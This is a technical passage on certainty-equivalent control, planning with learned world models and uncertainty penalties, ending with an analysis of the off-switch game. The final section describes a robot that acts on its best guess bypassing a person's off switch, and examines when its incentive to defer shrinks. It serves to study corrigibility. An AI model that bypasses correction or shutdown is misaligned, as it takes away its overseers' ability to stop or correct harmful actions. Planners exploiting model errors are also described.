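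The ε² result also helps when a controller learns while it runs. Its regret over T steps is its total cost minus what the best controller would have paid on average. Suppose it adds random noise of variance σ² to its inputs in order to learn. The noise itself costs about Tσ² in total. The estimation error is about 1/(σ√T), so the excess cost per step is about 1/(σ²T), or 1/σ² in total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is:

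1/σ² + Tσ²

This sum is smallest when σ² = 1/√T, which gives regret of order √T, nearly the best possible rate. If the guarantee were proportional to ε, the first term would be √T/σ, and the best bound would be of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

### When the estimate is too rough

Dean and colleagues tested both kinds of controller on a simulated system with three weakly linked parts, each of which grows by about 1% per step if left alone. The penalty on effort was 1,000 times the penalty on the state. They collected data in runs of six steps, designed controllers from the resulting estimates, and repeated the experiment 100 times. With 60 runs of data, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilized the true system in only about 80 of the 100 experiments.

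The failures came without warning because the Riccati equation gives a normal-looking answer even for a bad estimate. The robust procedure does give a warning when the uncertainty is too large, because it then finds no solution. When the certainty-equivalent controller did stabilize the system, its cost was often lower than the robust controller's.

A compromise tested in the same experiments required stability over the whole margin of error but otherwise minimized the cost under the best estimate. It performed nearly ten times better than the fully robust version. Mania and colleagues explain that when the estimation error is small, the stability requirement no longer restricts the choice of controller, so this procedure effectively returns the certainty-equivalent one.

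The heavy penalty on effort makes such systems fragile, because the best controller pushes only slightly harder than stability requires. Fujinami and colleagues illustrate this with x' = 1.05x + u + w and a penalty on effort 1,000 times the penalty on the state. If the engineer estimates the 1.05 as 1.01, the certainty-equivalent controller fails to stabilize the system. The table adds results from solving the same equations for other estimates.

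| Estimate of 1.05 | Input | Next state, before noise | Cost relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −0.042x | 1.008x | Grows without limit |
| 1.02 | −0.056x | 0.994x | 2.9 |
| 1.05 | −0.106x | 0.944x | 1 |
| 1.09 | −0.177x | 0.873x | 1.21 |

An estimate that is 0.04 too high raises the cost by 21%, but one that is 0.04 too low leads to instability. A controller that accounted for both possibilities would apply stronger control than the certainty-equivalent one.

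The earlier example with x' = 2x + bu + w shows the same effect. Suppose b is 1.06 with probability 0.9 and 0.46 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 1, so the certainty-equivalent input is −2x, which gives a variance of 1.01 in the likely case but leaves the system unstable in the unlikely one. Among inputs proportional to the state, about −2.4x has the lowest average variance, with 1.42 and 5.1 in the two cases, or 1.79 on average. Brainard's rule makes an action weaker when its effect is uncertain, but here the risk of instability makes the best action stronger.

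In robotics, the usual way to average over models is domain randomization. The designer draws many models from a region around the estimate and looks for the controller with the lowest average cost across them. A controller that fails to stabilize even a small share of the region has infinite average cost, so the controller with the lowest average must stabilize nearly every model in the region.

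Fujinami and colleagues prove that, with enough data, domain randomization matches the rate of certainty equivalence, which is the best any method can achieve. The region they sample from shrinks as data accumulate, so the two controllers converge. They also ran all three methods on the three-part system 500 times. Domain randomization and robust control both stabilized it with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomization later caught up with certainty equivalence, while robust control lagged behind. Their theory doesn't establish the early advantage of domain randomization, so it is only an experimental result so far.

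### When the state is hidden

Sensors often show only part of the state, through a noisy measurement y = Cx + v. If all the noise is Gaussian, the best estimate of the state comes from a Kalman filter:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = Ax̂ₜ + Buₜ + L(yₜ − Cx̂ₜ)

The filter predicts the next state from the model, then corrects the prediction by L times the difference between the actual and expected measurements. The optimal input is u = Kx̂, where x̂ is the estimated state and K is the same as it would be if the state were visible. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as taking the best policy for a visible state and applying it to the estimate.

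This result is the separation principle. One engineer can design the filter from the noise levels without knowing the costs, and another can design K from the costs without knowing the noise levels. It works because the inputs have no effect on the accuracy of the estimate. Subtracting the filter equation from the true dynamics gives the estimation error e = x − x̂:

eₜ₊₁ = (A − LC)eₜ + wₜ − Lvₜ

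The input has dropped out, so the controller can't learn more about the state by acting differently. But the terms cancel only if the filter uses the true B. If it uses an estimate B̂, a term (B − B̂)uₜ remains, and the inputs disturb the state estimate.

That disturbance can be enough to destroy stability. John Doyle proved in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) that optimal controllers of this type have no guaranteed stability margin, meaning that no amount of error in the input's effect is safe for all of them. His counterexample has two state variables that change continuously:

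- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂
- dx₂/dt = x₂ + u

The system is also noisy, and the sensor measures only x₁. With suitable penalties and noise levels, the optimal input is −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the filter corrects both estimates with the same gain d. We can make f as large as we like by raising the penalty on the state, and d as large as we like by raising the noise in the dynamics.

Now suppose the real actuator multiplies every input by m, while the filter and controller assume that m = 1. Stability requires:

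m < 1 + 1/(df)

With f = d = 10, an actuator just over 1% too strong makes the system unstable. If the controller could measure both variables directly, the same f would keep the system stable for any m above 0.2. So combining a good controller with a good filter can give a system that tolerates almost no error.

Mania and colleagues prove that the ε² result also holds with a hidden state. This is compatible with Doyle's counterexample because Doyle's proof rules out only a threshold for ε that works for every system, and theirs depends on the system.

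### How a controller can stop learning

In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum introduced dual control, in which a controller chooses its inputs both to regulate a system and to learn about it. Dynamic programming gives the optimal solution in principle, but the calculation has to track everything the controller might learn, which is usually impractical. A certainty-equivalent controller avoids that calculation, but it may never collect the data that would correct its model.

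Suppose a system's next state is −u plus noise of variance 1, and the cost is the average of x² + u². The current state has no effect on the next one, so the best input is always 0, with a cost of 1. Now suppose that unlucky early data lead to the model x' = 0.8x + 0.6u. The certainty-equivalent input for this model is −0.5x, and with that input the model predicts that the next state will be 0.5x plus noise.

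In the real system, the input −0.5x also makes the next state 0.5x plus noise. The measurements therefore fit the model perfectly, and the cost is 1.67, as the model predicts, although this is 67% above the minimum. The controller causes the persistence it is meant to remove. While it follows this rule, the data can determine only a − 0.5b, which equals 0.5 in both the model (a = 0.8, b = 0.6) and the real system (a = 0, b = −1).

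A small random change to the input would expose the error. Raising u by 0.1 lowers the next state by 0.1, but the model predicts a rise of 0.06. This is why the √T regret result requires exploration noise. The noise is a crude form of probing, since the controller adds it on a fixed schedule without calculating how useful the information would be.

Thompson sampling instead explores by drawing one model at random from the posterior, acting for a while as if that model were true, and then drawing again. *Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (2022) shows that this method reaches the same order of regret. The controller is still certainty equivalent between draws, but changing models varies its inputs enough to keep the data informative.

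Some systems can be learned without deliberate probing. In the example with x' = 2x + bu + w, the engineer knows the 2, so every nonzero input gives information about b. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, note that for LQR this holds if B is known, or if A is known and the optimal controller varies all the inputs independently. The excess cost at step t can then shrink as 1/t, so the regret grows only about as fast as the logarithm of T.

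Exploration noise won't help if the controller must take a separate sensing action, which carries a penalty, to learn the true state. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that a certainty-equivalent policy will never choose that action, however small the penalty.

### How far the squared-error result extends

Smooth nonlinear systems can behave much like linear ones. Wang and colleagues study repeated episodes of fixed length in systems whose equations are known except for a set of parameters. They assume that the dynamics are smooth, that an initial experiment can identify the parameters, and that the best controller changes smoothly with the parameters. If running the optimal controller also produces enough data to identify the parameters, the regret of certainty-equivalent control grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. Otherwise, a version with extra exploration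 has regret that grows with the square root of that number.

Fujinami and colleagues similarly found that, in a simulated pendulum, averaging over models did better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce, and that both improved at the same rate once there was more data.

Other recent guarantees for nonlinear systems are weaker. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) studies a controller that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first input and then plans again. One of its lemmas limits how much the optimal planned cost can rise when the parameters change. If J is the original cost, J̃ the new cost and δ the size of the change, the best choice of the lemma's free constant gives:

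√J̃ ≤ √J + cδ

If the original cost is zero, the new cost is at most c²δ². Otherwise, the bound on the increase includes a term proportional to δ, which dominates when δ is small.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove a performance bound for nonlinear systems with a hidden state. When the costs and dynamics are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a limited rate as the state changes, the bound is proportional to the largest expected error in the state estimate over all possible histories. This error may never shrink, even if the controller knows the dynamics perfectly, because its sensor may be poor. The bound can also grow quickly with the length of the task if small differences between states tend to widen.

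Limits on the states or inputs can make certainty equivalence suboptimal even when the engineer knows the dynamics. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli, 2014) shows that such limits break the future cost into several quadratic pieces. Replacing the noise by its mean is still optimal in parts of the state space where the noise can't push the system from one piece to another. In the paper's model of a building's heating and cooling system, it was optimal across the whole operating range.

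The squared-error result also depends on the action being continuously adjustable. It doesn't apply to a choice between separate options, such as deleting or archiving a folder, because the loss doesn't vary smoothly from one to the other. If the estimated value of each option is off by at most ε, the option with the highest estimate can be worse than the best option by up to 2ε.

Learned sensors need far more data. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) considers a system with known linear dynamics and a camera-like sensor, and trains a predictor to recover position from the sensor's output. With T training samples, its bound on the excess cost shrinks as T^(−1/(p+4)), where p is the number of position coordinates. For p = 2, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data, compared with twice as much for a bound inversely proportional to the amount of data.

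The bound shrinks slowly because the predictor has to be accurate everywhere the system might go. In one of their examples, the predictor is perfect within its tested range except at a single point, where it wrongly outputs a position of zero. A planned path takes an unstable system through that point, and the controller fails to correct for the system's true position. The system then reaches the edge of the tested range, where the predictor again outputs zero, and diverges. The predictor's average error over the tested range is zero, so a test that measured only average error would not detect the problem.

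## What goes wrong when a planner searches a learned world model?

In the previous example, a controller failed because its path happened to cross the one position where its learned sensor was wrong. When a planner searches a learned world model, the search itself can lead it to such errors. The planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, which is often a plan whose reward the model overestimates.

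### How the search finds the model's errors

The usual planning method, model predictive control, repeats these steps every time the machine has to act:

1. The planner draws many candidate sequences of actions at random, each covering a fixed number of steps.
2. For each sequence, the world model predicts the state after the first action. The planner feeds that prediction back into the model with the second action, and so on to the end of the sequence.
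3. The planner adds up the predicted rewards along each sequence.
4. It keeps the sequences with the highest totals, draws new ones that resemble them, and scores those too. Some planners repeat this step several times, and others skip it.
5. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result, and starts again.

A planner that searches a single learned world model is certainty equivalent, so it relies on the model's predictions as much for plans unlike anything in the training data as for plans similar to that data.

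Suppose a warehouse robot's model is right about 99% of possible plans, none of which earns a reward above 10. In the other 1%, the model leaves out a shelf and predicts a reward of 20 for a shortcut that really ends in a crash. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it picks one of these shortcuts whenever its candidates include one. The chance of that is about 10% with 10 random candidates and 39% with 50. With 500 it is over 99%, so the model is wrong about nearly every plan the robot carries out.

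This is a severe form of the optimizer's curse. Step 4 concentrates later candidates around the plans predicted to do best, including those whose predictions are wrong. The planner can also choose actions that lead to states with no training data, where the model's errors tend to be largest. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem "model exploitation" and cites an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell that planning on a model learned from a fixed set of recordings can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

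More search helps only if the model accurately predicts what the extra options will do. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that generates a video of what will happen if a robot pushes a block in a given direction. The planner generates a video for each candidate push and picks the push whose video shows the block closest to its target. On the paper's regret scale, the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. When 5% of the training recordings departed from the robot's default action, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 lowered the regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% did, regret stayed at about 0.75 regardless of the number of candidates.

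### Three ways to use several models

There are at least three ways to use an ensemble of world models, and descriptions of planning "with uncertainty" often confuse them. Below, f_b is the b-th of B models and r is the reward.

**Planning on the average model.** The planner averages the models' predictions at each step and follows that single predicted path:

- s̄ₜ₊₁ = (1/B) Σ_b f_b(s̄ₜ, aₜ)
- score = Σₜ r(s̄ₜ, aₜ)

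**Averaging returns.** The planner follows a separate path for each model, adds up the rewards on each path, and averages the totals:

- s_b,ₜ₊₁ = f_b(s_b,ₜ, aₜ)
- score = (1/B) Σ_b Σₜ r(s_b,ₜ, aₜ)

**Subtracting a penalty.** The planner lowers the reward at each step by an amount that grows with a measure of uncertainty u, such as the distance between the models' predictions:

- score = Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ·u(sₜ, aₜ)]

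The first is still certainty equivalence, with the ensemble's mean prediction as the point estimate. The second is marginalizing, to the extent that the ensemble represents the posterior, and the third is pessimism.

The three can lead to different choices. Suppose a delivery robot can take a narrow bridge, a wide field or a road. Crossing the bridge is worth 12, crossing the field 10, and taking the road 6, while falling off the bridge is worth −50. On the bridge or the field, one model predicts that the robot will drift 1 meter left, and the other predicts 1 meter right. Either drift would take it off the bridge, but the field is wide enough for both. The penalty subtracts 5 from the average return for each meter that the models' predictions lie from their mean.

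| Route | Average model | Average return | Average return minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | **12** | −50 | −55 |
| Field | 10 | **10** | 5 |
| Road | 6 | 6 | **6** |

The average model predicts no drift, which is impossible under either model, so the first planner drives onto the bridge. The second takes the field because both models predict the robot will get across. The third takes the road, although the field scores higher under both models.

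If one of the two models is right, the field is the best choice and the penalty wastes 4 points. The penalty is useful when both models could be wrong. If the chance that the field hides a ditch, with a loss of 50, is above 1 in 15, the road is better. A complete posterior would include the ditch, and a planner that averaged over that posterior would choose the road without any penalty. The penalty therefore partly makes up for possibilities that the ensemble leaves out. It works only if the models happen to disagree where those possibilities lie. If they make the same mistake, u is zero and the penalty has no effect.

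### Averaging returns: PETS

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) was an influential early system of the second kind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), Chua, Calandra and colleagues tested it on four simulated robot tasks. PETS used five neural networks, each trained on its own random resample of the data. Each network predicted a bell curve over next states instead of a single state, to represent noise as well. For each candidate sequence of actions, the planner simulated 20 paths and averaged their total rewards. After every trial, PETS added the new data and retrained the networks.

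PETS came in two versions. One used the same network for the whole of each simulated path, which treats the unknown dynamics as fixed. The other picked a network at random at every step, which treats the unknown dynamics as fresh noise. The example of mold on a warehouse wall illustrates the same distinction.

On a simulated two-legged runner, PETS matched the performance of two leading methods that learn without a world model, using 8 times less data than one and 125 times less than the other. Comparisons between versions of the system suggest that its performance depended mostly on how well the networks modeled noise and limited data, rather than on averaging returns. More elaborate ways of carrying uncertainty through the plan brought only minor improvements, even over following a single average path. PETS observed the real state before every action and gathered new data in every trial,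 so it could often correct a bad prediction before it did much harm.

PETS also was not designed to experiment by seeking out states where its networks disagree. Chua and colleagues left that to future work. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a descendant, PEARL, that first explores the states with the highest predicted variance to learn about them. So a system may seek out uncertain states or avoid them, depending on whether it can still collect data.

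### Penalizing uncertainty: MOPO and MOReL

In offline reinforcement learning, the system has only a fixed set of recordings and can't correct its model by trying new actions. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with a penalty. It trains a policy inside the world model instead of searching over action sequences at every step, but the policy can exploit the model's errors as a planner can.

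The argument for the penalty starts from an exact formula for how much the model overestimates a policy. Let γ be the discount factor, which shrinks the weight of a reward for every step of delay. Then:

predicted return − true return = γ · E[Σₜ γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ)]

The expectation is over paths in the model. G(s, a) is the expected value of the next state under the model minus its expected value under the true dynamics. If u is a reliable upper bound on the model's prediction error, G is at most c·u for some constant c. If we subtract λu from the reward at every step, with λ = γc, the policy's expected return in the model never exceeds its true return. The trained policy's true return is then at least that of any other policy, minus 2λ times the total discounted u along that other policy's predicted path. The trained policy can leave the recorded data if the expected gain justifies the risk.

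The λ in this proof is usually too large to be practical. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, λ is 99. The proof measures prediction error from 0, for a perfect prediction, to 2, for one that rules out everything that can happen. An error of only 0.01 at a step then brings a penalty of 0.99, nearly the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user set λ. They used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted as u, though this isn't guaranteed to bound the error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical penalty in such methods as a measure of disagreement between models, but Yu and colleagues' version also penalizes ordinary noise, however well the networks have learned it.

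Yu and colleagues tested MOPO against the same training method without the penalty on 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots. MOPO scored higher on 11 of them, although several differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The exception was a hopping robot with partly expert recordings, where MOPO scored 24, compared with 56 without the penalty and 112 for simply imitating the recordings. An expert scores about 100 on this scale. The penalty helped most when the task required new behavior. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle and the recordings showed it running straight ahead, MOPO's return was 2,531, compared with 14 without the penalty and 2,312 for the best recorded run.

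MOReL uses a sharp cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. A detector labels each combination of state and action as known or unknown. In practice, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a combination is unknown if the largest distance between any two models' predictions exceeds a threshold. If the policy reaches an unknown combination, the simulation moves to a HALT state that it can never leave, where every step has a reward of −κ.

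MOReL's policy can fall further short of the best policy the sooner the best policy would enter unknown territory. If it would do so at step T, the shortfall is at most 200 × 0.99ᵀ, assuming rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99, unlimited data and perfect planning. This limit is 1.3 for T = 500 but 73 for T = 100, when the maximum return is 100. Kidambi and colleagues reported that MOReL had the best results on 12 of 20 benchmark tests, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

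*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes how policies for real robots were trained on recorded data with a penalty based on MOPO's.

### Is disagreement a sign of danger?

These penalties measure uncertainty about the next state, not the chance of something bad happening. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested whether that uncertainty can stand in for the chance of harm. A simulated robot has to cross a 10-by-10-meter arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Its laser scanner measures distances in 32 directions, but it can't directly observe how the obstacles are moving. The planner scores 50 candidate sequences of ten steps each, minimizing the sum of the predicted distance to the goal, a small penalty for effort, and λ times a risk term.

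Wang changed only the risk term, keeping the planner, model and layouts the same, and ran 200 episodes for each condition. One term was the disagreement within an ensemble of three networks. Another was the output of a small network trained on records of past collisions to predict new ones. The other two used the smallest distance to an obstacle along the planned path and the time until that distance would fall below 0.4 meters. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

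| λ | Disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Wang's explanation is that the networks' disagreement was a poor measure of how close the robot was to an obstacle. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between the two was only 0.108, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative, at −0.06. Once the scanner had picked up a moving obstacle, the networks could predict it well. They disagreed more in open areas with little training data, so the penalty pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps.

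The rise from 26% to 34% could be due to chance, since the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 4.6 points if we treat the two sets of episodes as independent. Wang reports no test of this difference, although one that used the matching layouts might be more sensitive. The results make a large benefit from the disagreement penalty unlikely, and they clearly show that the learned predictor did better.

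The success of the minimum-distance term is not surprising, since a collision in this simulation is a distance that has become too small. Wang also measured danger by distance when calculating the correlation of 0.108. Disagreement did predict actual collisions, but weakly. About 60% of the time, it was higher in a state that led to a collision than in one that didn't, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The ensemble had only three similar networks, and a larger or more varied one might have done better.

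More importantly, the planner's objective contained no cost for collisions when λ was 0. The disagreement penalty therefore had to replace that cost, whereas MOPO subtracts its penalty from a reward that can already include a collision cost. A more direct test of averaging would give the planner a cost for collisions and average it over the ensemble's predictions. Wang's experiment didn't do this, so it is evidence against using disagreement as a measure of danger, but not against averaging returns.

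Wang limits the claim to tasks with hidden variables and hard constraints, and notes that uncertainty penalties work better when the system observes everything and outcomes change smoothly. The learned predictor also needs records of collisions to learn from. Collecting these is acceptable in a simulator but may not be with a real vehicle.

The same experiments show that a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a planner will do with it. One model had half the prediction error of another, yet their collision rates without a risk term were similar, at 12% and 14%. Errors mislead the planner when they differ from one plan to the next, because a model that overestimates every plan by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

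### Deciding when to trust the model

Two proposals from 2026 therefore judge the model one decision at a time. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, start from a reference policy that the system would otherwise follow. The system adopts the model's plan only if:

S − B − ξ > 0

S is the plan's predicted gain over the reference policy, B is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that gain, and ξ allows for the limited number of simulated runs. If S = 3, B = 2 and ξ = 0.5, the system follows the plan. If B is 2.6 instead, it keeps the reference policy and could test the model further. Unlike a penalty on uncertain steps, this rule can accept a plan despite a large possible error if the predicted gain is larger still, and can reject a plan that is barely better than the reference policy even if the possible error is small.

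It is hard to find a B that is both valid and small enough to be useful. Zhu and colleagues derive a worst-case bound that grows with the square of the plan's length. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, the model's rewards are exact, and its predicted probability for any event one step ahead is off by at most 0.01. For a 12-step plan, B is then 1.32, and the maximum gain is 12. For a 100-step plan, B is 99 and the maximum gain is 100, so almost no plan could pass.

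The alternative is to calibrate B on past decisions whose real results are known, making it large enough to cover the model's error in, say, 95% of them. If new decisions resemble the old ones and ξ is reliable, then in at most about 5% of all decisions the system will follow a plan that brings no improvement. The proportion of mistakes can be higher among the plans it follows. If only a tenth of plans pass, up to half of those could be mistakes and the 5% limit would still hold.

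In tests on small simulated worlds with 16 states, following every plan with a positive predicted gain did harm in 5.10% of 11,520 cases, and the new rule reduced this to 0.30%. In a second experiment, systems updated their policies while collecting data. They made 44 harmful updates without a check, 10 with a check and evenly spread data collection, and 4 when they collected data where it bore on a decision. When data were very scarce, the strictest version of the rule sometimes rejected every plan.

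Zhu and colleagues also applied the rule to language models that call software tools, using a second model to predict the effect of proposed corrections. They report that average task success rose from 63% to 92% for one language model and from 74% to 92% for another. But the results on one benchmark are inconsistent. Accepting every correction gave a success rate of 22.5%, while a rule that accepted 99.5% of the same corrections scored 35.1%. The success rates of two rules that differ on 0.5% of requests can't differ by more than half a percentage point, so the small-world experiments are better evidence.

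CURE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose for video models, bases its check on how well the training data cover the planner's choices. For every fixed action b, it calculates:

Cert(b) = predicted gain over always taking b − ε · ‖α_b − α_π‖

Here ε is the model's estimated error on recorded data. The weight α is the probability that a policy takes an action, divided by the action's frequency in the recordings. α_b is the weight for always taking b, and α_π is the weight for the planner. An action the planner always takes has a weight of 4 if it makes up 25% of the recordings and 200 if it makes up 0.5%, so the same model error counts for much more in the second case. CURE relies on the model if Cert(b) is above a small negative tolerance for every b. Otherwise, it collects new recordings where coverage is missing, as long as its budget allows, and retrains the model. Dual-Frontier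 falls back on a reference policy instead.

A version of the check that applies to single decisions separated good choices from bad ones. In the simulated block-pushing task, 22% of decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the same number of decisions by how closely the generated video matched a real one was worse than not selecting at all. Those decisions had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

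When there were very few recordings of unusual actions, adding 300 clips chosen by CURE reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding 300 clips from situations where the model was most uncertain reduced it only to 0.38, which fits Wang's finding that a model's uncertainty can be a poor guide. Spreading 300 clips evenly over all actions reduced it to 0.31, so most of the gain came from collecting varied data rather than from how CURE chose the clips.

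Kim and colleagues also tested pessimistic rules, averaging the results over four tasks. The best rule scored each action by a lower bound from ten world models. Its regrets were 0.428, 0.236 and 0.127 as coverage went from low to high, compared with 0.436, 0.257 and 0.126 for an ordinary planner with the same new clips at low coverage, so even ten models helped only slightly. The ordinary planner already favored actions common in the recordings, which may have left less for pessimism to correct. CURE had lower regrets than both, at 0.385, 0.178 and 0.107.

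Both methods compare against something weaker than the best policy. Dual-Frontier guarantees only an improvement on its reference, and CURE's check on a whole model compares the planner with policies that take the same action in every situation. CURE also chooses a single action for each scene, so its results give little evidence about long plans in which errors build up.

### When the best policy has to adapt

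All the planners so far choose their actions using only the evidence from training. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a system with limited training data should also plan to use what it observes while acting, even if its sensors show the full state.

One of their examples is a robot that feeds otters in a zoo. A map at the entrance shows where the otters are. The robot can read the map, or it can look through the windows of the enclosures, which finds the otters 95% of the time. It has learned to read the map of every zoo it trained on perfectly, so training favors the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows in a new zoo. Even though the map shows where the otters are, the robot can't be certain of their location because it may misread the map.

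Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, one complete environment is sampled from the posterior given the training data. The system observes the ordinary state but not which environment it is in. If the true environment comes from the prior, a policy's average return in this POMDP equals its expected return in new situations. The best policy may need memory, because what has happened so far is evidence about the environment.

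One experiment tested this by having a system name the item of clothing in a picture. The system loses 1 point for each wrong answer and keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose it gives a new picture a probability of 0.6 of being a shirt, 0.3 of being a coat and 0.1 of being a dress, and an episode ends after 20 guesses. A policy that takes the most likely label as true answers "shirt" every time and loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average. A policy that tries the labels in order of probability loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points. The best policy without a memory guesses at random with well-chosen odds and loses about 1.7. In the experiment, a standard learning algorithm repeated its wrong answers and scored worse on new pictures than versions that changed their guess.

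Penalizing uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. MOPO and MOReL both build uncertainty into a modified MDP, and every MDP has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. That policy repeats the wrong label just as the standard algorithm does.

Averaging returns as PETS does isn't enough either. Suppose six of ten networks predict that "shirt" is right, three predict "coat" and one predicts "dress". If each simulated path keeps one network throughout, the best plan is to try "shirt", then "coat", then "dress". The planner tries "shirt" and fails. It then plans again from the same picture with the same ten networks, so it tries "shirt" again. To move on to "coat", it would have to rule out the six networks that were just proved wrong, but PETS retrains its networks only between trials.

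Computing the best policy for an epistemic POMDP is infeasible in all but the simplest problems. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP, an algorithm that trains an ensemble of policies. They report that LEEP did significantly better than standard methods on unfamiliar levels of several video games.

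## When does uncertainty about the goal make a machine accept correction?

A machine that is uncertain about its goal can learn about that goal from a person who tries to switch it off. This gives it a reason to leave its off switch working, provided the person's judgment carries information the machine lacks. A machine that treats its best guess as true has no such reason, because it leaves no room for the person to correct that guess.

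### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a simple assistance game, a cooperative game in which a person knows the shared goal and a machine must infer it. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields U.
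- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Deferring to the person yields E[π(U)U] on average, and the better of the other two options yields max(E[U], 0). The robot's incentive to defer is the difference:

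Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person allows the action only if it does no harm, so deferring yields E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ is never negative. If U could be either positive or negative, Δ is above zero, because the person stops harmful actions and allows useful ones.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2. A rational person allows only the good action, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Δ is 4. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring yields:

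0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4, so the robot should defer even to a person who is wrong a third of the time.

Suppose the robot replaces its distribution with the mean, 2, and treats that as certain. It calculates that deferring yields 2 × (1 − e), since the person would allow an action worth 2 except by mistake. This is less than 2 at any error rate above zero, so the robot bypasses the person. If e is 0.1, deferring has an expected value of 5 under the original distribution, so the robot gives up 3 on average by acting on its best guess.

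This doesn't contradict the mean-reward theorem, because the person's decision carries information about U. If the robot defers, that decision depends on U and determines what happens next, so the weights in the theorem's proof depend on the reward.

The robot also has to treat the person's decision as evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast an off switch with a bolt of lightning, which would shut the robot down regardless of U. If the robot models the person as pressing the switch just as randomly, deferring yields only a fraction of E[U]. That can't exceed the value of the better option, acting or switching off, so even a very uncertain robot has no reason to defer.

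In the example, the person errs equally often whatever the stakes. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, similarly treat an irrational person as someone who always picks the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this is unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise:

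π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β makes the person's choices more random. If β = 5, the person is wrong 12% of the time when U is 10 or −10, but 45% of the time when U is 1 or −1.

### How the incentive shrinks

The incentive to defer falls as the robot becomes more certain. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that:

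Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(override)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, which measures how much more willing the person is to allow an action as its value rises. P(override) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from overrides being related to U, and the second is the loss from deferring if overrides were random.

The table applies this formula to an action with a mean value of 2. One person judges U perfectly, while the other sees U with a random error (standard deviation 2) and allows the action if it looks good.

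| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Δ with the perfect judge | Δ with the fallible judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.07 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The fallible judge is equally good in all three rows, but the robot defers only in the first. Raising the expected value of the action also reduces the robot's incentive to defer. With σ = 10 and the perfect judge, Δ falls from 3.07 to 0.83 when the expected value rises from 2 to 10.

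Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler pressing an off switch would be weak evidence about how well the car is driving.

A designer could make a robot defer more by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence supports, but the robot would then be less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, average value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty lowered that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

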